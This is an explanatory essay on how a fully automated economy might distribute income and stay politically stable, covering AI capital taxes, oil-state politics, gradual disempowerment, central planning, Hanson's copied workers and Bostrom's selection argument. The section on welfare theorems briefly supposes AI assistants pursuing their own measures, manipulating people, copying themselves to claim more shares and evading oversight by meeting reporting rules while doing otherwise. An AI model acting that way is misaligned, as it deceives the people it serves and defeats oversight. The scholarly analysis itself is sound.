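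Thompson's other argument is better. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 per cent did, because people had found new things to pay one another for. He expects them to go on wanting art, company and conversation from other human beings. In the models' terms, he is betting that human company is a bottleneck. If customers won't accept a machine at any price, the price of human company rises as everything else gets cheaper, and workers keep a large share of income. Restrepo bets the other way, asking whether anyone would turn down a tireless machine that matched the world's best therapists just because it wasn't human.

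In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions whether the labour share would reach zero. He points out that investors will keep adding machines only if each new one earns enough to cover its own loss of value and still reward the saver. AI hardware goes out of date fast. If it loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, machines must earn 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. Once they earn less than that, investors stop adding to them, and the owners' share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent. This is a good reason not to treat a labour share of zero as certain, although the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones cheaper, which reduces how much each must earn.

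Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as people still work. If savers require a 3 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means that machines have to earn 6 per cent before tax. Investors build fewer machines, workers have less to work with, and wages fall. Making the tax global wouldn't prevent this, because people can always spend their money instead of investing it. But Albrecht leaves out what the government does with the revenue, which could leave workers better off if, for example, someone who lost $1,000 in wages received a payment of $2,000.

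The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. He also thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. If output per person were a hundred times what it is now, 1 per cent of it would give everybody today's average income. But he doubts their unstated premises, above all that people would still control the AI systems and own the capital. If the law let AI systems own property, the best investors would be AI systems, and they would end up with nearly everything. Mowshowitz doesn't mind if somebody else owns a galaxy if he can enjoy his own share in peace, but he worries that great wealth turns into power.

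### Whether taxes could cover the cost

Modern governments get much of their money from taxes on wages, so if machines did the work, they would lose revenue just as more people needed support. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) puts inequality first among eight problems for policymakers. Anton Korinek has since worked out with Lee Lockwood what could replace taxes on wages.

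Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing consumption first. A constant tax on spending works like a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, so it reaches the owners of machines without discouraging them from saving. Governments could extend it to AI services that people buy for their own use. At this stage, Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing the computers and robots that businesses use, because that would discourage investment.

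A consumption tax would raise too little to fund payments to every adult if AI systems used most of what they produced to build more AI systems. Suppose a government wants to pay out a tenth of output, roughly the cost today of giving every American adult $12,000 a year. If people's spending makes up half of output, the government needs to take a fifth of that spending. If spending makes up only a twentieth of output, even taking all of it would raise only half the money needed.

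At that point Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, since whatever people take now can't grow for later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. If capital is worth two and a half times yearly output, as it is at the start of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, this tax raises a tenth of output, which is exactly enough for the payment.

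Governments could tax land and other natural resources, which owners can't move abroad. But Trammell and Patel put the income from natural resources at about 5 per cent of the world total, so even a tax that took all of it would cover only half the payment. Governments could also buy shares in AI companies early, through public investment funds, and pay out the returns. Korinek and Lockwood like this option because it works as insurance. If AI becomes hugely profitable, the public already owns part of it, and if it doesn't, most people still have their wages.

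In theory, a fully automated society could afford to support its people, and this would get easier as it grew richer. If output rose tenfold, the same $12,000 would take only 1 per cent of it. The transition could be harder. Restrepo notes that wages can fall when a machine replaces workers but is hardly more productive than they were. If this happened in many trades at once, the government would have to support many people without much extra output to tax. Neither Restrepo nor Jones and Tonetti expect this to last, but a few bad years could bring down a government.

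### What the models take for granted

These calculations all assume that someone can collect the tax. In February 2026, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a broader objection. He argued that most economic models of a world with AGI change a few numbers but keep today's institutions, although AGI could change those too.

Property is his clearest example. Owning a company or a house is mostly a matter of having an entry in a database, and that entry has force only because a state is able and willing to enforce it. Anyone who assumes that property rights will last is therefore also assuming a lot about who governs and who commands the police.

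Kulveit doubts several other assumptions. Economists usually take what people want as given, but an AI much cleverer than its users might shape their wishes as easily as parents shape those of a five-year-old. Most models treat humans as the only consumers. They also separate capital, which people own, from labour, which thinks and learns, but an AI system could be both. Kulveit is especially critical of the argument that people will always find work in which they have a comparative advantage. That argument depends on a worker being unable to do two jobs at once, but a second copy of a computer program can do the second job.

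He illustrates the danger with a model that depends on ten such assumptions. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6 per cent of cases. But as Yudkowsky argued in reply to Christiano, multiplying separate guesses misleads when the claims tend to be true together. For example, a state strong enough to protect property could probably also stop AI systems from owning it. Kulveit's criticism also applies more to some models than to others. Korinek and Lockwood allow for AI systems that use up resources for their own purposes, and Restrepo's account of wages would be useful even if it held for only a decade or two.

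The objection most weakens the answer about taxes. A 4 per cent levy on machines may be enough to support everyone, but it works only if the government still wants to support people whose work it no longer needs and can still make machine owners pay.

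## What countries living on resource income show about political stability

States such as Kuwait and Qatar live mostly on oil and gas, and their governments come closer than any others today to not needing their citizens' work. A small workforce, much of it foreign, produces most of their income. That income is largely resource rent, the money a scarce resource earns its owner beyond the cost of extracting it. Political scientists call a state that lives on such payments from abroad a rentier state. They have debated for decades whether the money makes governments less accountable to their people, an effect they consider part of the "resource curse".

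### How oil money could weaken citizens

A government funded by taxes needs its people to earn money and hand some of it over. People can hide their income, strike or leave, so the government often has to offer them something in return. Historians trace the early parliaments of England and France partly to kings who needed to raise taxes. A government funded by oil can skip this bargain, which early writers on the subject summarized as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American slogan.

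The political scientist Michael Ross did much to make the idea testable. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes how oil lets a government keep taxes low, buy off possible opponents with jobs and subsidies, and pay for more police and soldiers. An economy that grows by exporting oil may also never go through the social changes, such as wider education and more specialized work, that help people elsewhere to organize. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers had to listen to the merchants before oil, and became less accountable to them once it arrived.

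Taxes don't always produce democracy. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but hardly ever to demands for representation. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without giving its citizens a national vote.

In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) describes an experiment that tested the idea on 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Some received a "taxation" treatment and others a "windfall" treatment. Only the taxation treatment led people to monitor local officials more closely. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that closer monitoring leads to a change of government.

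### Why studies of oil and democracy disagree

In 2001, Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for factors such as income and religion. Many later studies found the same pattern. By 2014, a statistical summary of 29 of them, containing 246 separate estimates, had found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy.

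These studies mostly compare countries with one another, so the apparent effect of oil could come from some other lasting feature of oil states. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways, and researchers can't measure them all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records that go back as far as 1800. If oil harms democracy, rising oil income should leave a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such tendency.

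This method controls for anything about a country that never changes, such as its location or colonial past. But it makes it hard to learn anything from a country that has been autocratic throughout, and it is better at detecting quick effects than slow ones. A ruler may need years of high revenue to build up a loyal party and a reserve for emergencies. If so, decades of oil wealth could have a large effect even though one year of high oil prices will have little.

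Andersen and Ross (2014) also raise a historical objection in *The Big Oil Change*. Foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments there nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Long records therefore combine well over a century in which few governments had much oil money with about thirty years in which many did. Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's model, allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980, and found a strong effect after that date. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times if only countries with more than $500 of oil per person count as producers.

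Choosing a dividing date after looking at the data can create a result, but here the nationalizations give an independent reason for the date, and the result holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in the earlier work. Haber and Menaldo had counted 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as blessed or unaffected by their resources because most had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had democratized more.

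Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Without oil, the smallest of these would probably have been absorbed by a larger neighbour, so there are no similar statelets without oil to compare them with. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, the curse disappears from their results, and in some regions oil seems to have helped new democracies survive. Mexico and Indonesia both became democratic while they were major oil producers.

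Ross is less hopeful, since he found that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. The two sides are partly describing the same few countries. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier. The best-supported claim is that since about 1980, large oil revenues under government control have helped some autocracies last. There is much less evidence that these revenues destroy established democracies.

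The Gulf monarchies are unusual, but they are the most relevant cases for a society run by machines because their governments need their citizens' work least. They also share a region, a religion and a history of British protection, so nobody can be sure how much of their politics is due to oil.

### Norway's fund

Norway found oil in 1969 and pays its surplus oil revenue into a national fund. The fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026). That is about 4 million kroner, or more than $400,000, for each Norwegian.

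A rule limits how much Norway's government can spend from its oil fund. Withdrawals must on average stay within the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government puts at 3 per cent a year (Oil & Gas 360, *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund in 2026 budget*, 2025). If the return is as expected, the fund does not shrink. The actual return averaged 4.3 per cent from 1998 to 2025. *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* (Solsvik and Wagner, 2026) reports that the government has proposed withdrawing 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 per cent of the fund, for 2027.

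Norway's fiscal rule is a political agreement that parliament could drop, and 2026 was a tempting year to do so. War in Iran pushed energy prices up, and the state expected 721 billion kroner from oil and gas. According to Reuters' *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026), the government was unpopular and had no majority, but still said the extra money should go into the fund.

Norwegians get the benefit as public services instead of cash, and they still pay high taxes. In the Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, the planned withdrawal from the fund covers 26.8 per cent of budget spending, so other revenue must cover nearly three-quarters. The withdrawal equals 13.1 per cent of economic output outside oil and shipping. Norway can withdraw that much only because its fund is worth nearly five times that output. The United States would need a fund worth more than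 $100 trillion to pay out a tenth of its output each year at a 3 per cent withdrawal rate.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska received $900 million for drilling rights in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976 its voters created a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal annual dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2018) studied whether the dividend made people stop working by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had moved in the same way before 1982. The dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably did work less, but everyone's spending created jobs in local shops and services. A trial that pays a thousand scattered people can't detect this job creation, and it wouldn't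 happen in an economy where machines staffed the shops.

Alaska's dividend has been less secure than the fund that pays it. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but the dividend depends on a yearly vote. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the next election promising to restore the full amount, but legislators needed the money for schools and other services in a state that has had no income tax since 1980. In 2025 the state paid $1,000, though the formula still in state law would have paid well over $3,000.

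### The Gulf bargain

The Gulf monarchies offer their citizens much more than Alaska does. Kuwaitis and Qataris pay no income tax and get free health care and schooling, subsidized fuel and often a government job. More than three-quarters of employed Kuwaitis work for the state. In return, people accept that a ruling family makes the important decisions. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and jobs.

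Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, where citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population and about a twentieth of the workforce. For decades, foreign workers could not change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission, and Qatar relaxed those rules only after years of pressure in the run-up to the 2022 football World Cup. The workers produce much of what makes citizens comfortable but have no claim on the oil money.

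The arrangement has lasted more than half a century, through wars and several collapses in the oil price, so it is stable in at least one sense. It is less secure for citizens. Kuwait had the Gulf's strongest elected parliament until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship and the benefits that came with it. Many were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage.

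### Nauru's collapse

Nauru, a Pacific island of about ten thousand people, was for a while among the world's richest countries per person. It became independent in 1968 and soon took over the mining of its phosphate, a raw material for fertilizer. The government charged no income tax and put some of the profits into a trust, which held about A$1.3 billion in 1991, or well over A$100,000 for each islander.

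By 2002 only about A$138 million was left in Nauru's phosphate trust. The government had bought hotels, run an airline at a loss, and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. It borrowed against the trust as the phosphate ran out. Creditors took its Australian properties in 2004, and the country came to depend on aid and on payments for holding asylum seekers whom Australia didn't want to admit.

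Nauru held elections throughout, and its voters removed governments, sometimes several in a year, but the new governments also overspent. Democracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a public fund will survive, especially where a few families know one another and nobody outside checks the accounts.

### Whether institutions came first

| Place | Government when the money arrived | Who does most of the work | What limits spending |
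|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Long-established democracy with a capable civil service | Norwegians | A rule that the main parties agreed in 2001 |
| Alaska | Elected state government, under American courts | Alaskans | The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend |
| Qatar | Ruling family under British protection | Foreigners | The ruler's judgement |
| Nauru | New democracy with few trained officials | Largely foreigners, during the mining years | Very little, in practice |

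The table and *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* both fit the common view that resource money is safe in countries that had strong institutions before the money arrived. The paper studied 12 countries with the same method as the Alaskan study, comparing each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. Oil reduced democracy in most of the 12 over the long run, but not in those that were already highly democratic.

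Norway and Kuwait differed in their economies as well as their institutions. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of Norway's output and 46 per cent of Kuwait's, so Norway also had a large non-fuel economy, with workers and taxpayers who could object. Money can also damage institutions. In Brazil, a 10 per cent increase in federal transfers to towns was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found, and with less educated candidates for mayor.

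Guyana is now a test of how oil income affects a democracy that was already fragile. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and oil money more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. For *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) interviewed politicians, diplomats and other experts, and concluded that oil had not caused the country's political troubles. They blame ethnic rivalry and a winner-take-all electoral system. The ruling party had refused to give up power for five months in 2020, when oil production had barely begun. But the study covers only the first few years of oil income, and its effects on politics seem to build up slowly.

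### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this history to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that once AI does the work, governments and companies will earn their money from it and lose their reason to invest in people, much as rulers with oil income can neglect their citizens.

Laine had set out part of the reasoning in an earlier essay about capital after AGI. For the past two centuries, he argued, a country that wanted to be strong needed skilled workers, prosperous customers and enough freedom for science to flourish, so its government had selfish reasons to treat people well. If AI replaces labour, a government would gain more by spending on machines. He expects money to buy results more easily than ever, because anyone who can pay for the computers can copy the best AI worker, while people who start with nothing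 lose the one thing they had to sell, their labour. His main fear is a society in which nobody can rise and those on top never have to listen to the rest. He worries less about hunger, since governments could still pay everyone an income.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, officials and audiences. They expect people's votes and spending to count for less as AI takes over these roles. The losses would reinforce one another, for example if companies run by AI used their profits to influence the law. Drago and Laine describe powerful people who no longer need everyone else. Kulveit and his colleagues think the powerful could lose control too, since a president who relied on AI for all advice and administration might have little real say. This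 could happen without any AI rebelling, and they consider it a possible existential catastrophe because people might never regain their influence.

### Did states serve people because they needed them?

Both works rely on the historical claim that states came to serve their people because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Some good evidence supports this. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women, in 1918, after a war that had required both. The United States lowered its voting age to eighteen in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

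But rulers who need workers can also force them to work. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people and made labour scarce across the continent. Peasants in much of western Europe gained freedom and better pay, but over the following centuries landlords further east bound theirs more tightly to the land. American planters' need for slaves did not lead them to treat slaves well either.

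Governments also support people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, who rarely work and don't fight in wars. But pensioners vote, and younger people have reasons to support this spending, since they expect to be old one day and don't want to support their parents alone. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and the government would no longer need the cooperation of a working majority. Being needed seems to have given ordinary people bargaining power, though they still had to use it. The vote may preserve some of that power after their work is no longer needed, as long as governments still obey election results.

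### How far oil resembles AI

The rulers of oil and gas states still depend on workers, though mostly on workers abroad. Qatar, for example, sells gas to economies that run on human labour and buys their machinery, medicine and weapons. Foreign governments can also protect a ruler or put pressure on one, as they did over Qatar's treatment of migrants. If the whole world economy were automated, there would be no outside economies that depended on workers, and rulers might be less constrained than any emir is now.

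Oil and phosphate also run out, and their prices fluctuate. A ruler who expects the money to end has a reason to educate citizens and develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia has been trying to do since 2016. Countries have also tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked. Income from AI could instead keep growing, which would remove the danger of depletion that ruined Nauru and make a dividend easier to afford, though the government might never need its people again.

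Citizens of oil states can still work. Nauruans could look for jobs when their country's trust fund failed, and an unhappy Kuwaiti engineer can move to London. The option to work gives some independence even to people who live entirely on government money. They would lose that option if machines did every job better and more cheaply.

AI may be less dangerous than oil in one respect, because private companies own most advanced AI today. Before the 1970s, when private foreign companies took most of the profit from oil, it did no measurable harm to democracy. A government would have to tax AI companies to collect their money, as it now taxes workers. But it would then have to bargain with a few very rich companies, which might ask for things that voters don't want. If the state took over the AI industry to share its profits, it would collect the money directly, as oil governments have done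 since nationalization. A public wealth fund that owned small stakes in many companies would give the government less control than a state AI monopoly.

The oil record is most worrying for countries that are already autocratic when the money arrives, which would include China but not the United States. However, AI income could become far larger relative to the rest of the economy than oil ever was in Norway, so the safety of established democracies with oil wealth is a less certain guide to how they would fare with AI income.

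### Who could stop a public dividend

For an economic system to last, no group able to overturn it should gain by doing so. In a democracy, the legislature may be the group most likely to undo a dividend. Alaska's legislators legally cut the state's dividend because they preferred this to bringing back an income tax. Voters could also spend the fund too fast, as Nauru's governments did. A constitution can make both harder by protecting the payment as well as the fund.

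The owners of the machines have more at stake. If a dividend takes a tenth of output and the owners keep the rest, abolishing it would raise their income by about 11 per cent. If they would lose everything by failing, they should try only when the chance of failure is below 10 per cent. If output then grew until the same dividend took only 1 per cent of it, the chance of failure would have to be below 1 per cent. Growth therefore makes a fixed dividend safer from greedy owners. But people who see it fall behind everything else may want a larger one, and the calculation leaves out anyone who wants power more than money.

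Keeping the money abroad can help protect it from a usurper. Norway invests its whole fund abroad, mainly to avoid overheating its own economy, but this also means that anyone who seized power in Oslo would need the cooperation of foreign banks and courts to get the money. During Libya's uprising in 2011, other countries froze tens of billions of dollars belonging to its national fund, so Muammar Gaddafi couldn't spend that money on the war. An AI dividend would have this protection only if other countries had independent governments that were willing to help.

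Whether protests succeed depends above all on who commands the police and the army. In Tunisia, the army declined to save the president from the protests of January 2011, and he fled. A month later, large crowds in Bahrain demanded a greater say in government. The ruling family there had recruited many of its police from abroad, neighbouring monarchies sent troops, and the protests failed. The two countries differed in other ways, but soldiers are more likely to hesitate when their own relatives may be in the crowd. An automated force would have no relatives in the crowd, so citizens who lived on a dividend would need some other assurance that it would refuse an order to attack them, and that the government couldn't reprogram it to obey.

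## Theoretical arguments about which economic systems would last

Oil states sell oil on the world market and buy most of what their people want there, so none of them has had to work out how a whole economy should use its resources. A fully automated society would have to do so, and its system would also have to survive alongside others. Nobody has tried this, so there is little besides theoretical argument to rely on, and some of the best arguments are about a century old.

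### Planning without prices

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the public owned all the machines and the government decided what they made, the government could not tell whether it was using them well. Suppose it is considering a railway that would save coal and travelling time but use steel, land and labour. In a market economy, planners could put a money value on each of these and see whether the railway was worth building. Mises held that steelworks and land have meaningful prices only when separate owners buy and sell them, and nobody does that when the state owns everything.

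The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would raise the price of steel when steel ran short, lower it when steel piled up, and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. Near the end of his life, Lange added that a computer could solve the equations for prices in less than a second, and he called the market a computing device from before electronics.

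Lange was more or less right about the arithmetic. The simplest planning problem is

x = d + A × x

where d lists the final goods people want, A records how much of each product goes into making the others, and x is the total amount of everything the economy must produce. A planner can solve it in rounds, starting with the final goods, then adding the inputs for those, then the inputs for the inputs, until the additions become tiny. If ten million products each need a hundred inputs, one round takes a billion multiplications. Fifty rounds take fifty billion, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a minute. Choosing between different ways of making each product takes longer, but that is also a job for a computer.

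Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, asked where the numbers in d and A would come from. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs his 1945 essay, the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, tied to their particular situations, and often out of date before anyone could collect it. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

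Supporters of planning take this objection seriously. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) argues for planning in physical quantities, such as kilos of rice. It treats computation as a solved problem but grants that a planner still would not know what to compute. The simulation in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares central and decentralized planning, but it starts from fixed production recipes, so it doesn't test how anyone would discover them.

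### What advanced AI would change about planning

AI weakens Hayek's argument in one respect. Much of the knowledge he meant belonged to workers who could not put it into words, such as a mechanic who could hear that a bearing was about to fail. If robots did that work, their observations would already be data, and a planner could copy all of it. However, private companies would use the same robots and computers to invent more products and change them faster, so the economy would become harder to plan even as planners became more capable.

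Information about what people want would still be in their own heads, and people often don't know they want something until somebody offers it to them. Nobody in 1990 could have told a planner how much they would pay for a smartphone. AI might predict people's wants from their past behaviour, but that behaviour mostly involves things that already exist. Cybersyn, for example, collected figures on what Chilean factories were producing, but not on what Chileans wanted the factories to produce. In a market, an entrepreneur can act on a hunch that most experts think is foolish, and loses money if the experts are right.

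A planner also needs people to report truthfully, and faster computers would not have corrected the false figures that Soviet planners received. Factory managers understated what they could make because a good year led to a higher target for the next one. The ministries that blocked OGAS, a proposed national computer network for economic planning, were hiding similar information.

A central authority can sometimes make it in people's interest to be honest. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that elections and auctions both collect scattered information in one place. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an hour on a powerful computer is worth $100 to you and the next bid is $80, you pay $80 whether you bid $85 or $100. You gain nothing by bidding less than the hour is worth to you, and you lose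 it if you bid below $80.

Bidding works because bidders spend their own money. Anyone who could get the hour for free would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much they value it. A planner could give everyone an equal budget of points to bid with, but then the economy would have prices and private budgets again, much as Lange proposed.

Someone also has to decide the economy's goals. Markets give the most weight to the wishes of the people with the most money, while a plan's controllers choose what it prioritizes. Voters could settle a few large questions, such as how much goes to hospitals and how much to space telescopes, but not the mix of ten million products. An AI planner would need instructions for everything voters left open, and whoever wrote those instructions would have more economic power than any Soviet finance minister did.

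### Markets in which AI systems take part

The usual alternative is to let markets decide what to produce and let governments decide how much each person has to spend. Its main theoretical support comes from the two welfare theorems. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. The first theorem is that competitive markets lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome if certain conditions hold. The second is that a government can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

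The proof of the first theorem is short. If you prefer another basket of goods to the one you bought, it must cost more than you could afford, or you would have bought it. If some people prefer another outcome and nobody likes it less, the baskets in that outcome would together cost more, at current prices, than everything the economy can produce, so the economy can't deliver it. The argument assumes that people know what they want and choose it for themselves.

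Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy in which AI systems also make choices, and gives three examples of conditions that could fail:

- A person's AI assistant may buy what scores well on its own measure instead of what the person wants.
- A company's AI may change what customers want, so that they are satisfied with something they would not otherwise have chosen.
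- AI may produce fakes that nobody can tell from the real thing, so good and bad products sell at the same price.

According to Perrier, the loss from using an assistant with slightly wrong goals can't exceed twice the assistant's largest error. If satisfaction is measured from 0 to 100 and the assistant is never wrong by more than 5 points, its owner can lose at most 10. For example, the assistant might overrate one hotel by 5 points and underrate a better one by 5, and so book the first even though the owner would have liked the second almost 10 points more. This limit doesn't apply to manipulation, which changes the owner's scale of satisfaction.

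When one of these conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, though the market may still work quite well. Perrier accepts that economists have long known about unfaithful agents, manipulation and fakes, but expects AI to make them much more common.

A companion paper by Perrier does the same for the second theorem, which matters more for a society that lives on dividends. The standard proof then needs seven conditions. One is a technical requirement about the shape of the set of possible outcomes, which the original theorem also needs in some form. AI could break any of the other six:

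| What has to hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Institutions agree on whose welfare counts | A court treats an AI system as property, while a regulator treats it as a being with interests |
| Rules govern copying and self-modification | An AI system entitled to one share makes a thousand copies of itself after the government has set the shares |
| An AI system's preferences are settled, or a rule determines which ones count | The system wants different things in different settings |
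| Nobody manipulates people between the payment and their purchases | A company's AI persuades people to sign away their dividends |
| The law directly protects rights that money can't replace | A government pays people cash for losing the right to refuse an AI's decision |
| The government can check what actually happened | An AI system meets every reporting rule but does something else |

If these conditions fail, a government can no longer treat fairness and efficiency as separate problems. It has to decide on rights and rules about AI together with incomes.

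This is a useful checklist, but it doesn't mean that markets with redistribution would collapse. Real governments have never met even the original conditions. For example, the theorem assumes transfers that don't change anybody's behaviour, whereas real taxes discourage some of the activity being taxed. Norway has still managed well enough. An economy can also be efficient without being stable. If one person owns everything and everyone else starves, the economy can still be Pareto efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owner with slightly less.

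### Owning things in common

People can also share a resource without putting a government or a private owner in charge of it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities where such sharing lasted with those where it failed. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 let villagers graze only as many cows on the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Villagers could not easily break the rule unnoticed, and the pasture survived for centuries. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation canals for even longer.

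Ostrom found eight features that the lasting cases had in common:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most users can help to change the rules.
4. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
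7. Outside governments let the users run their own affairs.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside larger ones.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence largely supported Ostrom's principles. But she had drawn them from communities that managed pastures, forests, fisheries and canals, and most of those communities were small.

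O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a commons, which would suit computing power better than trained models. Computing power is a little like pasture, since two people can't use the same chip at the same moment, and a town could run a shared data centre under Ostrom's rules. Copying a trained model doesn't use it up. The danger is that somebody will misuse it, and the small first penalties in Ostrom's rules are a poor response to an offence that could kill millions of people.

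The seventh feature is the hardest to keep among rivals. England had working commons for centuries, until Parliament passed thousands of acts between about 1750 and 1850 that turned shared fields and pastures into private property. Many of those commons had not failed by Ostrom's standards, but the people who wanted the land had more influence in Parliament than the people who used it.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

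Competition is a problem for every arrangement described so far, and Robin Hanson has worked out in the most detail what unrestrained competition might do. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which he calls an em (short for emulation), on a computer. An em can do the same work as the person it came from, and anyone with a spare computer can run another copy.

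*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) illustrates the effect on wages with a contract lawyer who has become an em and is deciding whether to copy herself. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a computer to run a copy costs $2,000 a year, and she thinks life is worth living on $3,000. She can borrow the money for a copy, which will easily repay the loan. She keeps making copies until there are so many contract lawyers that their wage falls to about $3,000. Most other lawyers may find this appalling, but a few who are willing to copy themselves are enough to lower the wage this far.

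In the later book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware once ems copied from a thousand different people were competing for jobs. Scarce skills would no longer earn much extra, because the best surgeon would be as easy to copy as the worst. Hanson told Gizmodo that training would add little either, because employers could spread its cost over all the copies. If training costs $1 million and there are ten thousand copies, it adds only $100 to the cost of each.

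Total output grows quickly even as wages fall. Suppose the number of workers doubles every year and output doubles every two years. After ten years there are 1,024 times as many workers and 32 times as much output, so income per worker is 1/32 of what it was, and a wage of $64,000 would have fallen to $2,000. Wages stop falling at roughly the cost of running a worker, because below that nobody makes more copies. This is the Malthusian regime again, except that the population grows through copying instead of births.

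Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities, but AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. But his argument about wages requires only that workers be cheap to copy, and ordinary AI systems are even cheaper to copy than ems. An AI system that wants nothing for itself would work without the extra $1,000 that persuades the lawyer.

Human wages might also fall. Epoch AI argues that each additional worker adds less to output if other equipment doesn't keep up, and that computing power is much easier to expand than infrastructure such as the American railway network. Better technology could offset this for a while, but land and energy would eventually run short.

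### Bostrom on what competition selects for

Low pay need not make life worthless, and Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries that competition could remove the things that make life good, or even the beings who could enjoy them. In one scenario, ems use specialized software for their arithmetic, then their writing, then their decisions, because the software does each job better. Ems who keep doing these jobs themselves gradually lose out. The economy could end up richer and more complex than ever, with no conscious beings in it. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious, but those who never stop for jokes, music or friendship outcompete the rest.

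Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either is likely. People enjoy art and play partly because these helped their ancestors survive or attract mates, and copied workers might not need mates. Showing off can also demonstrate ability, but an inspector could check a worker's abilities with fewer resources.

Groups that lose this competition might not die out. Suppose 99 per cent of the economy belongs to people who save enough for their wealth to grow by 3 per cent a year, and the other 1 per cent to owners who spend nothing on enjoyment and whose wealth grows by 4 per cent. After 500 years the first group would own only about 44 per cent of the total, but they would be over two million times richer than at the start, if resources lasted that long. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because most of the universe's resources would eventually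 go to beings who got nothing worthwhile out of them.

He considers two remedies. A society could try to prevent ruthless competitors from appearing, but some people are already ruthless, and others could become so whenever minds learned or changed. It could instead change which competitors succeed, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidizing beings who keep a full inner life. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals. The same selection would then happen between countries, and that country would have to give up its policy or fall behind.

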